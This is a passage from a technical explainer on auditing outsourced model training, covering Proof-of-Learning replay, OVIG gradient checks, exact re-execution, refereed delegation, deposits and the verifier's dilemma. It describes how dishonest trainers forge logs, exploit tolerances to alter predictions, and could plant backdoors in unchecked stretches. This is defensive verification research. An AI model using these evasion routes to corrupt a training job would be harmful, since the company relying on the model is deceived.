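For some classes of models, the trainer's help barely reduces the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with 2d² possible inputs, in which every model labels exactly half of the inputs "yes" and the rest "no". Suppose the correct label is always "yes". Every model is then wrong on half of the inputs, and the best model is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To check that a model is close to the best, the verifier has to learn a good deal about how often different inputs come up, which takes at least on the order of d examples. Learning a good model without the trainer's help takes only about d log(d) examples.

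A buyer could avoid this problem by dropping the requirement that the model belong to the class. The trainer could then send the model that always answers "yes", and the verifier could confirm it with a few examples. The general √d bound would still apply, because it holds whether or not the final model has to come from the class.

### Cheaper kinds of data

Verification can also work when the verifier's data is easier to get than the trainer's. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer can obtain the label of any input it chooses, while the verifier has only random labelled examples. The verifier needs labels for chosen inputs, so it asks the trainer for them. It designs the questions so that it already knows some of the answers, and because the trainer can't tell which, a trainer that lies often will probably get caught.

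The protocol covers a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can learn this class from random examples alone, so a buyer could verify a model it had no practical way to train. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that every label is correct, neither of which is true of customer messages.

Others have since developed these ideas. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) provides general tools and uses them to build protocols for several classes of Boolean functions. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies spot checks to the more practical question of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and reduces the verifier's work from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε². A buyer could use it to check a claim about the influence of training data, but not whether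 the model is close to the best achievable.

### Comparison with a named algorithm

Many buyers would be satisfied with the result that a standard method normally gives. Mutreja and Shafer therefore replace the best model in a class with the output of a stated algorithm A:

L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε,

where h_A is the output of A and E is the average over its possible runs. They use the average because the verifier can't know which examples a particular run would have drawn. This definition suits the many methods that work well in practice without any proof that they find the best model.

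Their theorem covers algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries, such as "what share of messages mention a card and have the label 'lost card'?" The verifier runs the algorithm, gets the answers from the trainer and checks them against its own examples. The number of examples needed depends on how many cells the queries divide the data into. Ten yes/no features, for instance, create up to 1,024 cells. If each batch of queries covers every combination of s cells, answering the queries to within τ takes at least on the order of s/τ² examples, while checking the trainer's answers takes about √s/τ².

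Neural-network training also uses averages over the data, since a gradient is an average over a batch. But a network responds differently to almost every message, so the number of cells would be enormous and the theorem would probably offer no useful saving.

### The distance to the message-sorting job

No efficient protocol of this kind is known for large neural networks, and Mutreja and Shafer write of PAC verification in general that "very little is currently known". Their proof gives a lower bound of (0.005√d − 3)/ε² labelled examples, which suggests that a fully general protocol would be too expensive for the company anyway.

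As a rough guess, let d be the model's 8 billion parameters and ε be five points. The verifier would then need at least 178,000 labelled messages, which would take about 740 hours to label at 15 seconds each. This estimate assumes a yes/no version of the task and a guarantee that holds only two times in three. The bound applies to protocols that must work for every possible distribution of messages. A narrower class or a protocol designed for real customer messages might need fewer labelled messages, but nobody has built one for models of this size.

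The company can get one-sided evidence much more cheaply by paying for another training run with different settings, or hiring a second trainer, and testing both models on the same held-out set. If the new model scores 95% and the delivered model 92%, the delivered model was not within two points of the best achievable, sampling error aside. If several serious attempts fail to beat the delivered model, the company has some reason to think it is close to the best achievable, but no proof.

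## Re-running a sample of training steps

To check whether the trainer of the message-sorting model really ran 10,000 steps on the ordered data, the verifier can load a saved state from the middle of the run, repeat the next few steps, and compare the result with the next saved state. A test of the finished model can't show whether the trainer ran those steps. Repeating only a sample of the steps takes less computation, but the verifier may miss the false ones. Even when the trainer was honest, the results rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

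### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a full procedure. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check workers who share one training job. During the run, the trainer logs four things:

- the model's weights after every k steps
- the examples used in each step, identified by their position in the dataset
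- a hash of those examples
- the settings of each step, such as the learning rate.

The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, it must supply a log for that model too. In the running example, the hash of the base model settles this point.
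2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of those moves and repeats the k steps with the logged examples and settings.
4. It accepts the move if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where W′ stands for the weights it computed, W for the weights in the log, d for a measure of distance and δ for the tolerance.

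A common choice for d is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights. For a job with E passes, the verifier repeats E × Q × k steps. If the message-sorting log had a checkpoint every 500 steps and the verifier checked one move in each of the three passes, the verifier would repeat 1,500 steps, or 15% of the run.

Jia and colleagues check the steps that change the weights most, because honest training usually changes them gradually, while a log pieced together from unrelated runs contains a sudden jump. In their test of such a log, one check per pass was enough to find the jump. The same number of random checks would have found it once in 390 attempts. A trainer who knows the rule also knows which steps nobody will check, so the researchers suggest adding some random checks.

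To choose δ, they compared the error of an honest replay with the distance between two models trained independently on the same task. For a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, the error was about 0.1% of that distance after one step, but 95.5% when they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training separately rather than retrain the whole model and compare the final weights. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), by the same researchers, puts δ at about 1% of the distance between independently trained models.

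### How many steps to check

Random checks are harder to plan around, and the chance that they catch a false log is easy to calculate. Suppose that b of the N logged steps would fail a replay and the verifier picks s different steps at random. The first pick misses the bad steps with probability (N − b)/N, the second with probability (N − b − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these s fractions gives the chance of missing every bad step, so

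Pr[caught] = 1 − C(N − b, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − b/N)^s.

If 100 of 10,000 steps are bad and the verifier checks 300 at random, it catches the trainer about 95% of the time. If only one step is bad, the chance is 300/10,000, or 3%. If the trainer stopped after 5,000 steps and invented the rest, five checks would catch it 97% of the time.

To reach 95%, the verifier needs about 3N/b checks. This depends on the share of bad steps, not the length of the run, so 300 checks would also be enough for a run of a million steps if 1% of them were bad. Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer that skips work to save money, because it has to skip many steps to save much, but poor at catching one that needs to tamper with only a few steps.

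A bad step changes all the weights that follow, but a replay of a later step will still match if the trainer computed that step correctly from the altered weights. *ReplayAudit* therefore counts only the steps that a given check would reject. In its example of a 200-step run with ten checks, the chance of catching a single such step is 5%. If there are ten such steps, the chance of catching at least one is 41%.

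Storage limits this method more than computing does. To replay a single step, the verifier needs the complete training state before it, which for the message-sorting model takes 80 GB, including the optimiser's state. Saving this at every step would take 800 TB. Saving every 500 steps reduces that to 1.6 TB, but the verifier would have to reach each sampled step by replaying from the last state saved before it. Checking 300 random steps this way would mean repeating more than nine-tenths of the run.

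A practical audit of this job would therefore draw whole stretches, for example two of the 20 stretches of 500 steps. The formula still applies, but N and b now count stretches. The audit has a 10% chance of finding the 100 bad steps if they all fall in one stretch, and is certain to find at least one if every stretch contains some.

In *ReplayAudit*, the trainer commits to the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and the verifier directs most of its checks to steps where these look unusual. The researchers tested this on 100-step runs, aiming for a 90% chance of picking at least one bad step. When five steps used four times the ordered learning rate, the verifier needed 12 checks instead of the 37 needed with random sampling, and the audit took 49% less time. But when the trainer had skipped five weight updates, the skipped steps didn't look unusual. The verifier needed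 46 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer.

The researchers set these numbers of checks knowing which steps were bad, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A dishonest trainer could also report false values that look ordinary, and replay would expose them only if the verifier happened to pick those steps.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Single precision, a common format that uses four bytes per number, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10⁸, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. As a result,

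(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a similar example and attributes numerical differences between runs to this property. A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used training library, warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same random seed.

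These differences are usually tiny at first, but they can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the GPU type, GPU count and batch size changed. That model was already trained, whereas during training each step starts from the rounded result of the last, which helps explain why the repeated run in *Proof-of-Learning* ended so far from the original.

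The differences can also be removed instead of tolerated. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on a CPU. The next section covers audits that require an exact match.

### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier that accepts small differences can't tell whether they come from rounding or from tampering. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) examines this problem in a system where a trusted processor checks gradients computed by an untrusted GPU. When the GPU computed honestly, the two results were extremely close on most steps, but on a few the gap was at least ten times larger. A tolerance set for the typical steps would reject honest runs, while one set for the rare steps would let a dishonest trainer alter every step by up to that larger amount.

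Small deviations can also add up. Suppose the verifier accepts a difference of up to τ per step. If honest rounding errors of that size pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and after 10,000 steps their sum would be around √10,000 × τ, or 100τ. A trainer that pushed the weights in the same direction every time could reach 10,000τ without failing a single check. (This ignores the way training itself enlarges or shrinks earlier errors.)

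Ge and colleagues respond by limiting the total difference as well as each individual one. Their verifier recalculates unusual steps at higher precision, adds up the differences it accepts on the steps it checks, and stops the run when the sum exceeds a budget. Because the trainer doesn't know which steps the verifier will check, the sum also gives a limit that the deviation over the whole run probably doesn't exceed.

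### No theorem on the cost of forgery

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reports that researchers later produced false logs that passed Proof-of-Learning's checks and took fewer resources to make than the training they supposedly recorded.

Jia and colleagues had set out to prevent exactly this. One of their two cost requirements was

E[cost of honest training] ≤ E[cost of a false log that passes],

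where E again means the average. They supported it with experiments and an argument about working backwards. Someone who has only the final weights and wants to reconstruct the previous ones must solve an equation containing the gradient at those unknown weights. Checking even one candidate solution requires a gradient calculation, which is most of the work in a training step. Undoing the steps one by one should therefore cost at least as much as training.

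The researchers call this a conjecture and say they know of no way to prove it. Even a proof would leave a large gap, because the conjecture covers only one method of forgery and soundness has to hold whatever the trainer does. Hash functions such as SHA-256 also rely on an unproved assumption, but more than 20 years of attempts have failed to break it. In contrast, the first false logs that took little compute to make appeared within about a year of *Proof-of-Learning*. Reuel and colleagues add that a full repair depends on a better understanding of how training algorithms behave.

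A delegated job gives a forger less freedom than an ownership dispute. The company can fix the base model, data order, random seed and settings in advance, so the trainer can't choose them to suit a false log. If the company also checked every step and required the replay to match exactly, only one log could pass. If it checks only a sample of steps and allows a tolerance, the trainer can still exploit the unchecked steps and the accepted differences.

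### OVIG compares gradients

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues whose commitments and random draw earlier sections described, tries to make the accepted differences too small to be useful. The trainer saves its state every s steps, where s is called the stride, and commits to all the saved states before the draw. For each stretch of s steps drawn, the verifier repeats the steps from the committed starting state. This gives two sets of final weights, the verifier's and the trainer's. The verifier calculates the gradient at each set on the same batch of examples and compares the two gradients rather than the weights themselves.

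The reason for this extra step is that equally large changes to the weights can have very different effects on the model. For a small change,

change in gradient ≈ H × change in weights,

where H is a table showing how each slope of the loss responds to each weight. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and a loss of 50a² + 0.5b². Its gradient is (100a, b). Moving either weight by 0.001 gives the same distance between the weights, but the gradient changes by 0.1 in the first case and only 0.001 in the second. The gradient comparison is therefore stricter about changes that matter more to the loss. By the same formula, it responds weakly to changes that barely affect the loss on that batch.

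OVIG also checks how the sizes of the differences are distributed, because a single distance can hide this. For example, the Euclidean distance is 2 whether four gradient entries each differ by 1 or three match and the fourth differs by 2. OVIG sorts the differences by size and checks them at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does this for both the absolute differences and the differences relative to the size of the gradient. A stretch passes only if all 46 values stay within their limits.

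To set those limits, someone runs the same short piece of honest training on different GPUs and records the largest difference for each gradient entry. Su and colleagues did this on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. For deployment, they multiply the limits by three as a safety margin.

### False rejections and attacks

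Su and colleagues first tested the limits without the safety margin. They calibrated the limits on 100 steps and applied them to the next 3,000 honest steps. The highest false rejection rate on either the absolute or the relative measure was 0.433%.

They then reused limits from one job on another, this time with the margin. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no false rejections in 1,000 honest steps per combination. Changing the trained layers or the maximum input length caused at most one. However, limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest steps on general instructions. The reverse caused no false rejections. If the 1.1% rate applied independently to each stretch, an audit of 25 stretches would fail an honest trainer about 24% of the time. A company should therefore recalibrate when it changes the kind of data.

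In the main detection test, the researchers altered 200 of 1,000 stretches by leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an outdated gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, or changing the input data. OVIG rejected all of the altered stretches and none of the unaltered ones. With a stride of one step, the differences for altered stretches were typically at least 700 times the limits.

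In the harder test, the trainer knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change particular predictions. With no check, it succeeded in 86% of attempts on the language model, Qwen3-4B, and in all attempts on the two classifiers. The table shows how often it succeeded when the verifier compared weights by Euclidean distance, as Proof-of-Learning can, and when the verifier used OVIG.

| Model | Weights, stride 1 | Weights, stride 100 | Weights, stride 2,000 | OVIG, all strides tested |
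|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 5% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The weight comparison becomes weaker as the stride grows, because honest differences accumulate over a longer replay and the tolerance has to grow with them. These results are good evidence for comparing gradients, but they cover only the two measures, not the complete Proof-of-Learning procedure. The researchers designed both OVIG and the attack, and a different attack might do better. Even no successes in 100 attempts per model would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

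These results apply only to stretches that the verifier replays. In OVIG's main cost example, a run of a million steps has 500 stretches, and the audit covers 25 of them. The audit catches a trainer that cheats in 50 stretches about 93% of the time, but one that cheats in a single stretch only 5% of the time. To deter cheating that the audit would probably miss, OVIG relies on a deposit that the trainer loses if it fails the audit. The next section explains how such penalties work.

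### What OVIG costs and assumes

The 14.3% computing overhead mentioned earlier is for that example, with a stride of 2,000 and five verifiers who each replay 5% of the stretches. Replaying 1% would reduce the overhead to 3.1%, and replaying 10% would raise it to 28.4%. Shortening the stride to one step, with 5% of steps checked, raises the total computation to about 16 times that of an unverified run, because the verifiers have to load and authenticate 50,000 separate pieces of evidence.

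The longer stride also reduces the evidence the trainer must keep from 90.60 TiB to 46.48 GiB, a factor of 1,996. The amount sent to each verifier falls by about the same factor, from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB. Even these smaller figures come from a favourable case, because the job trained only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters and used a simple optimiser that stores nothing between steps. Each saved state therefore took about 0.1 GB, while a saved state of the message-sorting model is roughly 800 times larger.

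Su and colleagues assume that nobody can alter a commitment after posting it or predict which stretches of training the audit will draw. They also assume that most verifiers are honest, that someone calibrated the limits honestly before the run, and that the trainer keeps the evidence available. Finally, they assume that trainers act in their own financial interest, which would not hold for a malicious trainer willing to lose its deposit to plant a backdoor.

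OVIG claims to detect only deviations that push the gradient differences beyond the limits, which its developers call "gradient-visible". It does not cover attacks aimed directly at the optimiser's memory. The researchers also warn that the limits may stop working after a large change to the model, training method, software or hardware.

*ReplayAudit* warns that a passed audit shows only that the checked stretches match the records, not that the whole history is correct or the final model is good. This applies to any sampled replay. A replay also takes the committed data as given, so it doesn't check whether they were the right data. *Training Witnesses* and other schemes in a later section address that question.

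For the message-sorting job, replaying two of the 20 stretches would take about half a GPU-hour. Calibration would take more GPU time. If the company used five stretches, as OVIG did, it would run 2,500 honest steps and then repeat them on every other type of GPU it wanted to allow. With two other types, that comes to 7,500 steps, or three-quarters of the job, which makes sense only if the company can reuse the limits for later orders. If it already had the limits, it could replay all 20 stretches for $10 to $23, the same as the original computing cost.

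## Settling disputes by exact re-execution and penalties

Honest runs of the same job on different chips don't ordinarily produce identical weights. In an example from Badash and colleagues, the same short calculation gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. If honest runs always matched exactly, a verifier would need no tolerance for rounding and could compare hashes instead of gigabytes of numbers. Any mismatch would then prove that somebody had not run the job as ordered.

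The simplest solution is for the verifier to use the same hardware as the trainer. If it rents the same number and type of GPUs and runs the same software, it needs only a deterministic mode, in which repeated runs on one set-up give identical results. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, list an overhead of 2% for one system with such a mode, Megatron Core. Large developers already use deterministic training for their own reasons, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end. But an outside verifier can't always get the trainer's hardware, so researchers have looked for ways to make different chips produce the same results.

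### Rounding away the differences

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer calculate at a higher precision than the finished model needs and round the result after every layer. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 6.4999 and the auditor repeating the run gets 6.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 6 and 7, which widens the gap from 0.0002 to 1.

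The trainer therefore logs the direction in which it rounded each result near a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies it. The trainer marks all other results "ignore", because copying the direction every time would cause new errors. For example, if the trainer rounded 6.9999 up to 7, an auditor who computed 7.0001 and also rounded up would get 8.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They tried every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU as trainer and auditor, and the weights matched exactly each time. Training took 20–40% longer for the trainer and 30–70% longer for the auditor.

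The main drawback is the size of the log, which came to about 20 MB per 512-token step for GPT-2 after compression. At 15,000 tokens per step, the 10,000 steps of the message-sorting job would produce nearly 6 TB of log even with GPT-2, and the company's model is about 70 times larger.

Almost none of that log is necessary, since the GPT-2 auditor had to correct only about 21 roundings per step. But a dishonest trainer could exploit these corrections. If the run has n places where the auditor will copy the trainer's choice, the trainer can pick from 2ⁿ slightly different models. The researchers consider the risk limited because all of these models come from the specified data and settings, so the trainer can't add a backdoor of its choice this way. Still, 21 places per step add up to over 200,000 in a run of 10,000 steps, and the researchers say the effect needs more study. In their tests,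 rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits instead of 32, removed the need for corrections but made training slower.

### Fixing the order of additions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) needs no log because its software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. When a computer multiplies two matrices, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU work on different entries at the same time but adds the products within each entry one by one, from first to last.

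This leaves part of the GPU idle. Training Llama-3.1-1B took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4, and LoRA fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter version took 126% longer. These figures are for four-byte numbers on a single GPU, and none of the researchers' GPUs had enough memory to train all 8 billion parameters in that format.

Gensyn, which developed Verde, has since used RepOps for a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. They also fixed the order in which the 48 H100s combined their gradients, and they provide a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and check that the result matches exactly.

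A tampered step goes unnoticed until someone replays it. The reproducible version ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised PyTorch, not counting the time for hashing. The run took 27.8 days, or 3.7 years of work for a single H100, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the audit.

CertiSum avoids most of this slowdown by using the 4-bit number formats of the newest chips. These chips add up the products in single precision, which can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). The products of 4-bit numbers are whole multiples of a small unit, so if their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no rounding occurs and every order gives the same sum. In a test with Qwen3-8B-Base, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the results. CertiSum uses a quick test to identify results that are certain to be exact and calculates the others with a slower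 exact method.

Rhyner and colleagues trained this model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and obtained identical weights and optimiser states. For models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, steps with larger inputs took 11.8–60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, but were still faster than in 16-bit training. Of the methods that work across chips, this one is the closest match for the message-sorting job, if the company accepts 4-bit training.

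### Two trainers and a referee

Once honest runs of the same job match exactly, the company can give the job to two trainers. If they return the same hash, it accepts the model. If not, at least one of them is wrong, and a referee finds out which. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. The protocol by Arun and colleagues guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, while a majority vote works only if most trainers are honest. The company can act as the referee itself, because the referee never has to train the model.

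Two dishonest trainers can still defeat the procedure. No dispute arises if they return the same false result, and if their false results differ, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. The company should therefore choose trainers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, which could happen if both rent from one data centre. It also pays for the job twice, on top of the cost of making the runs reproducible.

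The scheme of Srivastava and colleagues requires a second training run only if the client becomes suspicious. The client then asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor's results differ from the trainer's, the auditor must show where they differ, which protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

### Finding the disputed operation

Suppose the two trainers of the message-sorting model return different final weights. Both started from the same base model, so at some step they must have begun with identical weights and ended with different ones. The referee asks each trainer for the hash of its state after step 5,000 of 10,000. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. Each comparison halves the range. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, 14 comparisons are always enough to find the step.

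| Comparison | State compared | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 5,000 | Same | 5,001–10,000 |
| 2 | After step 7,500 | Different | 5,001–7,500 |
| 3 | After step 6,250 | Different | 5,001–6,250 |
| 4 | After step 5,625 | Same | 5,626–6,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 13 | After step 6,139 | Same | 6,140–6,141 |
| 14 | After step 6,140 | Same | 6,141 |

The trainers agree on the state before step 6,141 and disagree on the state after it. Under the rules of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer that doesn't provide a hash in time fails the audit.

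Hashing every state would take too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimiser memory of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 computer, while a step of the message-sorting job takes 0.45 seconds on its four GPUs. Verde therefore spreads the search over several rounds. With a saved state every 500 steps, each trainer sends 20 hashes, and the referee finds the first stretch on which they disagree. The trainers re-run only that stretch, with a hash every 25 steps, and then the disputed 25 steps one at a time. The re-running happens only when there is a dispute, and it adds less than 6% to each trainer's work.

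The second search covers the operations within step 6,141. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, gradient calculations and the optimiser's update. The trainers record each operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. In Verde, the hash from the first search is the root of a Merkle tree built from these records, so a trainer can't swap in different records later. The referee looks for the first record that differs between the two trainers.

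The referee's method depends on where the two trainers differ. If they performed different operations, the referee checks which one the company ordered. If an input differs, the referee traces its origin. A weight must match the state both trainers agreed on before the step, and a result from an earlier operation must match the record of that operation, which is the same for both trainers. The referee has to run the operation itself only when the operation and inputs are the same but the outputs differ.

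For example, the disputed operation might multiply a 15,000 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. That takes 2 × 15,000 × 4,096², or about 5 × 10¹¹, arithmetic operations, one 14-millionth of the whole job. An ordinary laptop could do it in seconds or minutes, but it would have to round exactly as the trainers' GPUs did. The referee could use RepOps if the trainers did too. If both trainers used ordinary software on the same type of GPU, the referee could use Badash and colleagues' simulator, which has to be given only the type of GPU and worked on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

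Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes Verde in use, but for checking evaluations in a prediction market rather than training jobs.

### How large a deposit deters cheating

Running every job twice is wasteful if most trainers are honest. Under optimistic verification, which *Game of Coding* describes for blockchains, the client accepts each result unless someone disputes it. Gensyn proposes a version for training in which one trainer does the whole job and a verifier reruns one randomly chosen segment. The trainer risks losing far more than its fee if the rerun doesn't match, so even a small chance of being caught can deter cheating.

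Comparing the trainer's expected profits from honest work and from cheating gives the size of the penalty. Let R be the fee, C the cost of honest work, S the amount the trainer saves by cheating, q the chance that an audit catches the cheating, and D the deposit that a caught trainer loses along with the fee.

Profit from honest work: R − C

Expected profit from cheating: (1 − q)R − qD − (C − S)

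Honest work pays better when

D > S/q − R.

Suppose a trainer is paid $20 for work that costs $15, and can save $10 by cheating, with a 20% chance of being caught and losing both the fee and a deposit D. An honest trainer earns $5. A cheating trainer spends $5, so the expected profit is 0.8 × $20 − 0.2D − $5, or $11 − 0.2D. The deposit therefore has to exceed $30 to make cheating less profitable than honest work. If the chance of being caught fell to 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $80.

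To save $10 of the $15, the trainer has to skip about two-thirds of the steps, so replaying one random stretch catches it about two times in three. The company can therefore reach a one-in-five chance of catching it by replaying one stretch in 30% of jobs, at an average cost of about 23 cents per job. The same deposit also deters smaller cheats, because a trainer that skips only a tenth of the steps is less likely to be caught, but its saving shrinks in the same proportion.

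Wrongful rejections make deposits riskier for honest trainers. If audits reject a share f of honest jobs, the condition becomes D > S/(q − f) − R. At the 0.5% per job that Su and colleagues assume for OVIG, the deposit has to rise only to about $31, and an honest trainer loses an average of 26 cents per job. At 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $80 and the average loss would be at least $10, twice the trainer's profit, so honest trainers would refuse the work. Exact re-execution has an advantage here because an honest run should never fail a comparison of hashes, so the company can ask for a large deposit without driving honest trainers away.

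OVIG instead requires the penalty to cover at least the verifiers' fee, which must cover their costs, so a trainer that fails the audit pays for it.

### Verifiers who stop checking

These calculations assume that someone performs the audits. If the deposit deters almost all trainers from cheating, a hired verifier that reports "pass" without checking will nearly always be right. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

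A reward for finding fraud doesn't solve this problem. Replaying one of the 20 stretches costs about 75 cents. If the company offers $100 for each false run found, checking pays only if the verifier finds fraud in more than 0.75% of its audits. The better the deposit deters fraud, the less often the verifier finds any. *It Takes Two* (2024) states more generally that no reward with a fixed upper limit can cover the cost of checking as the share of cheats approaches zero. A simulation study of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), also finds that the problem gets worse when there are fewer invalid transactions, and suggests that operators make sure there are some.

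Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) had already designed a system, TrueBit, around this idea in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. TrueBit occasionally orders the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. If one job in 1,000 contains a planted error and each check costs 75 cents, the jackpot has to exceed $750 to cover the cost of checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner call these jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel" because they attract people who want to collect without doing the checks.

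Planting errors is also awkward in training, where each step builds on the last. One deliberately false stretch would spoil everything after it.

### Incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines random audits with planted deviations that don't damage the model. It revises the Proof-of-Learning procedure, whose tolerance for mismatches attackers had learned to exploit. The rules set the random seed, the trainer posts a hash of the weights after every stretch of training, and verifiers replay randomly chosen stretches and require the hashes to match.

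The researchers also ask for a weaker kind of security. Their mechanism doesn't have to catch every false run. It has to ensure that training the whole job honestly brings a higher expected profit than training only part of it, which they call incentive security. Suppose the trainer of the message-sorting model does a share ρ of the stretches honestly, invents the rest and pays no deposit. If the verifier replays s random stretches, the trainer passes with a probability of at most ρˢ, so its expected profit is at most

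20ρˢ − 15ρ dollars.

With one check, a trainer that does half the work expects to earn $2.50, compared with $5 for doing all of it. With two checks, it expects to lose $2.50. No deposit is necessary here because the company audits every job.

The full proof also covers races in which only the first trainer to finish gets paid, so cutting corners improves the chance of winning. In these races, the number of checks that Zhao and colleagues require grows with the logarithm of the number of stretches, but it can stay constant if the deposit is comparable to the fee.

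To keep the verifiers honest, the trainer runs some stretches of training, called flags, with one of two alternative seeds. Flags are valid training, so they don't harm the model. The trainer commits to their locations in advance. A verifier that can't reproduce a stretch with the normal seed tries an alternative one and reports which flag it found. It earns a reward for each correct flag and loses twice as much for a wrong report. There are two kinds of flag because a verifier could otherwise report "flag" after any mismatch without checking further.

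Suppose that a fifth of the stretches in the message-sorting job are flags. The researchers' formula then requires a reward of just over $8.25 per flag. An honest verifier earns an average of $1.65 per stretch and spends about 90 cents on computing, so checking is now profitable even if every trainer is honest. A verifier that reports "normal" every time without checking loses an average of $3.30.

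This is expensive for a small job. The design uses five verifiers so a majority can settle disagreements. If each replays two stretches, their rewards come to about $16.50, more than the $15 the training costs. The flags also help dishonest trainers a little, because a trainer can claim that an invented stretch was a flag and escape detection half the time when it is checked.

Zhao and colleagues tested the mechanism on two small image-recognition tasks. They divided each training run into 1,000 stretches, and each of five verifiers checked 50 of them. Checking an honest run took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% for all five. In the tests without a race between trainers, honest training was the most profitable strategy even with a single check. But they used only one computer, so they didn't test whether different chips would produce the same results. For that case they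 suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, which would partly bring back the problem they set out to avoid.

The mechanism deters trainers who cheat to save money, but not those who gain something else from a corrupted model. If a trainer tampers with one of the 20 stretches and the verifier replays one at random, the audit catches the tampering only 5% of the time. Suppose a backdoor in the message-sorting model is worth $1,000 to the trainer. By the same reasoning as before, the deposit would have to exceed 0.95 × $1,000 / 0.05 − $20, or about $19,000, and no contractor would put up that much for a $20 job. The company also wouldn't know how much the backdoor was worth to the trainer.

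Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifiers could check the stretches with unusually large weight changes first, but leave the details to future work. Against such a trainer, the company would do better to replay all 20 stretches and require an exact match, which works no matter how much the trainer has to gain.

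## Checking which data the model was trained on

An exact replay of every step would also show which data the trainer used, but replaying a large job in full takes too much computation, and an outside auditor may not be allowed to see the training data. Researchers have therefore looked for less demanding ways to check two kinds of claim. An inclusion claim is that the trainer used certain data, such as all 500,000 customer messages. An exclusion claim is that the trainer did not use certain data, such as the test messages, or used only the declared data.

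A verifier can support the claim that a model was trained on the declared examples by finding traces of them in the model. Checking that the trainer used no other data is harder, because that data could be any text, including text the verifier has never seen.

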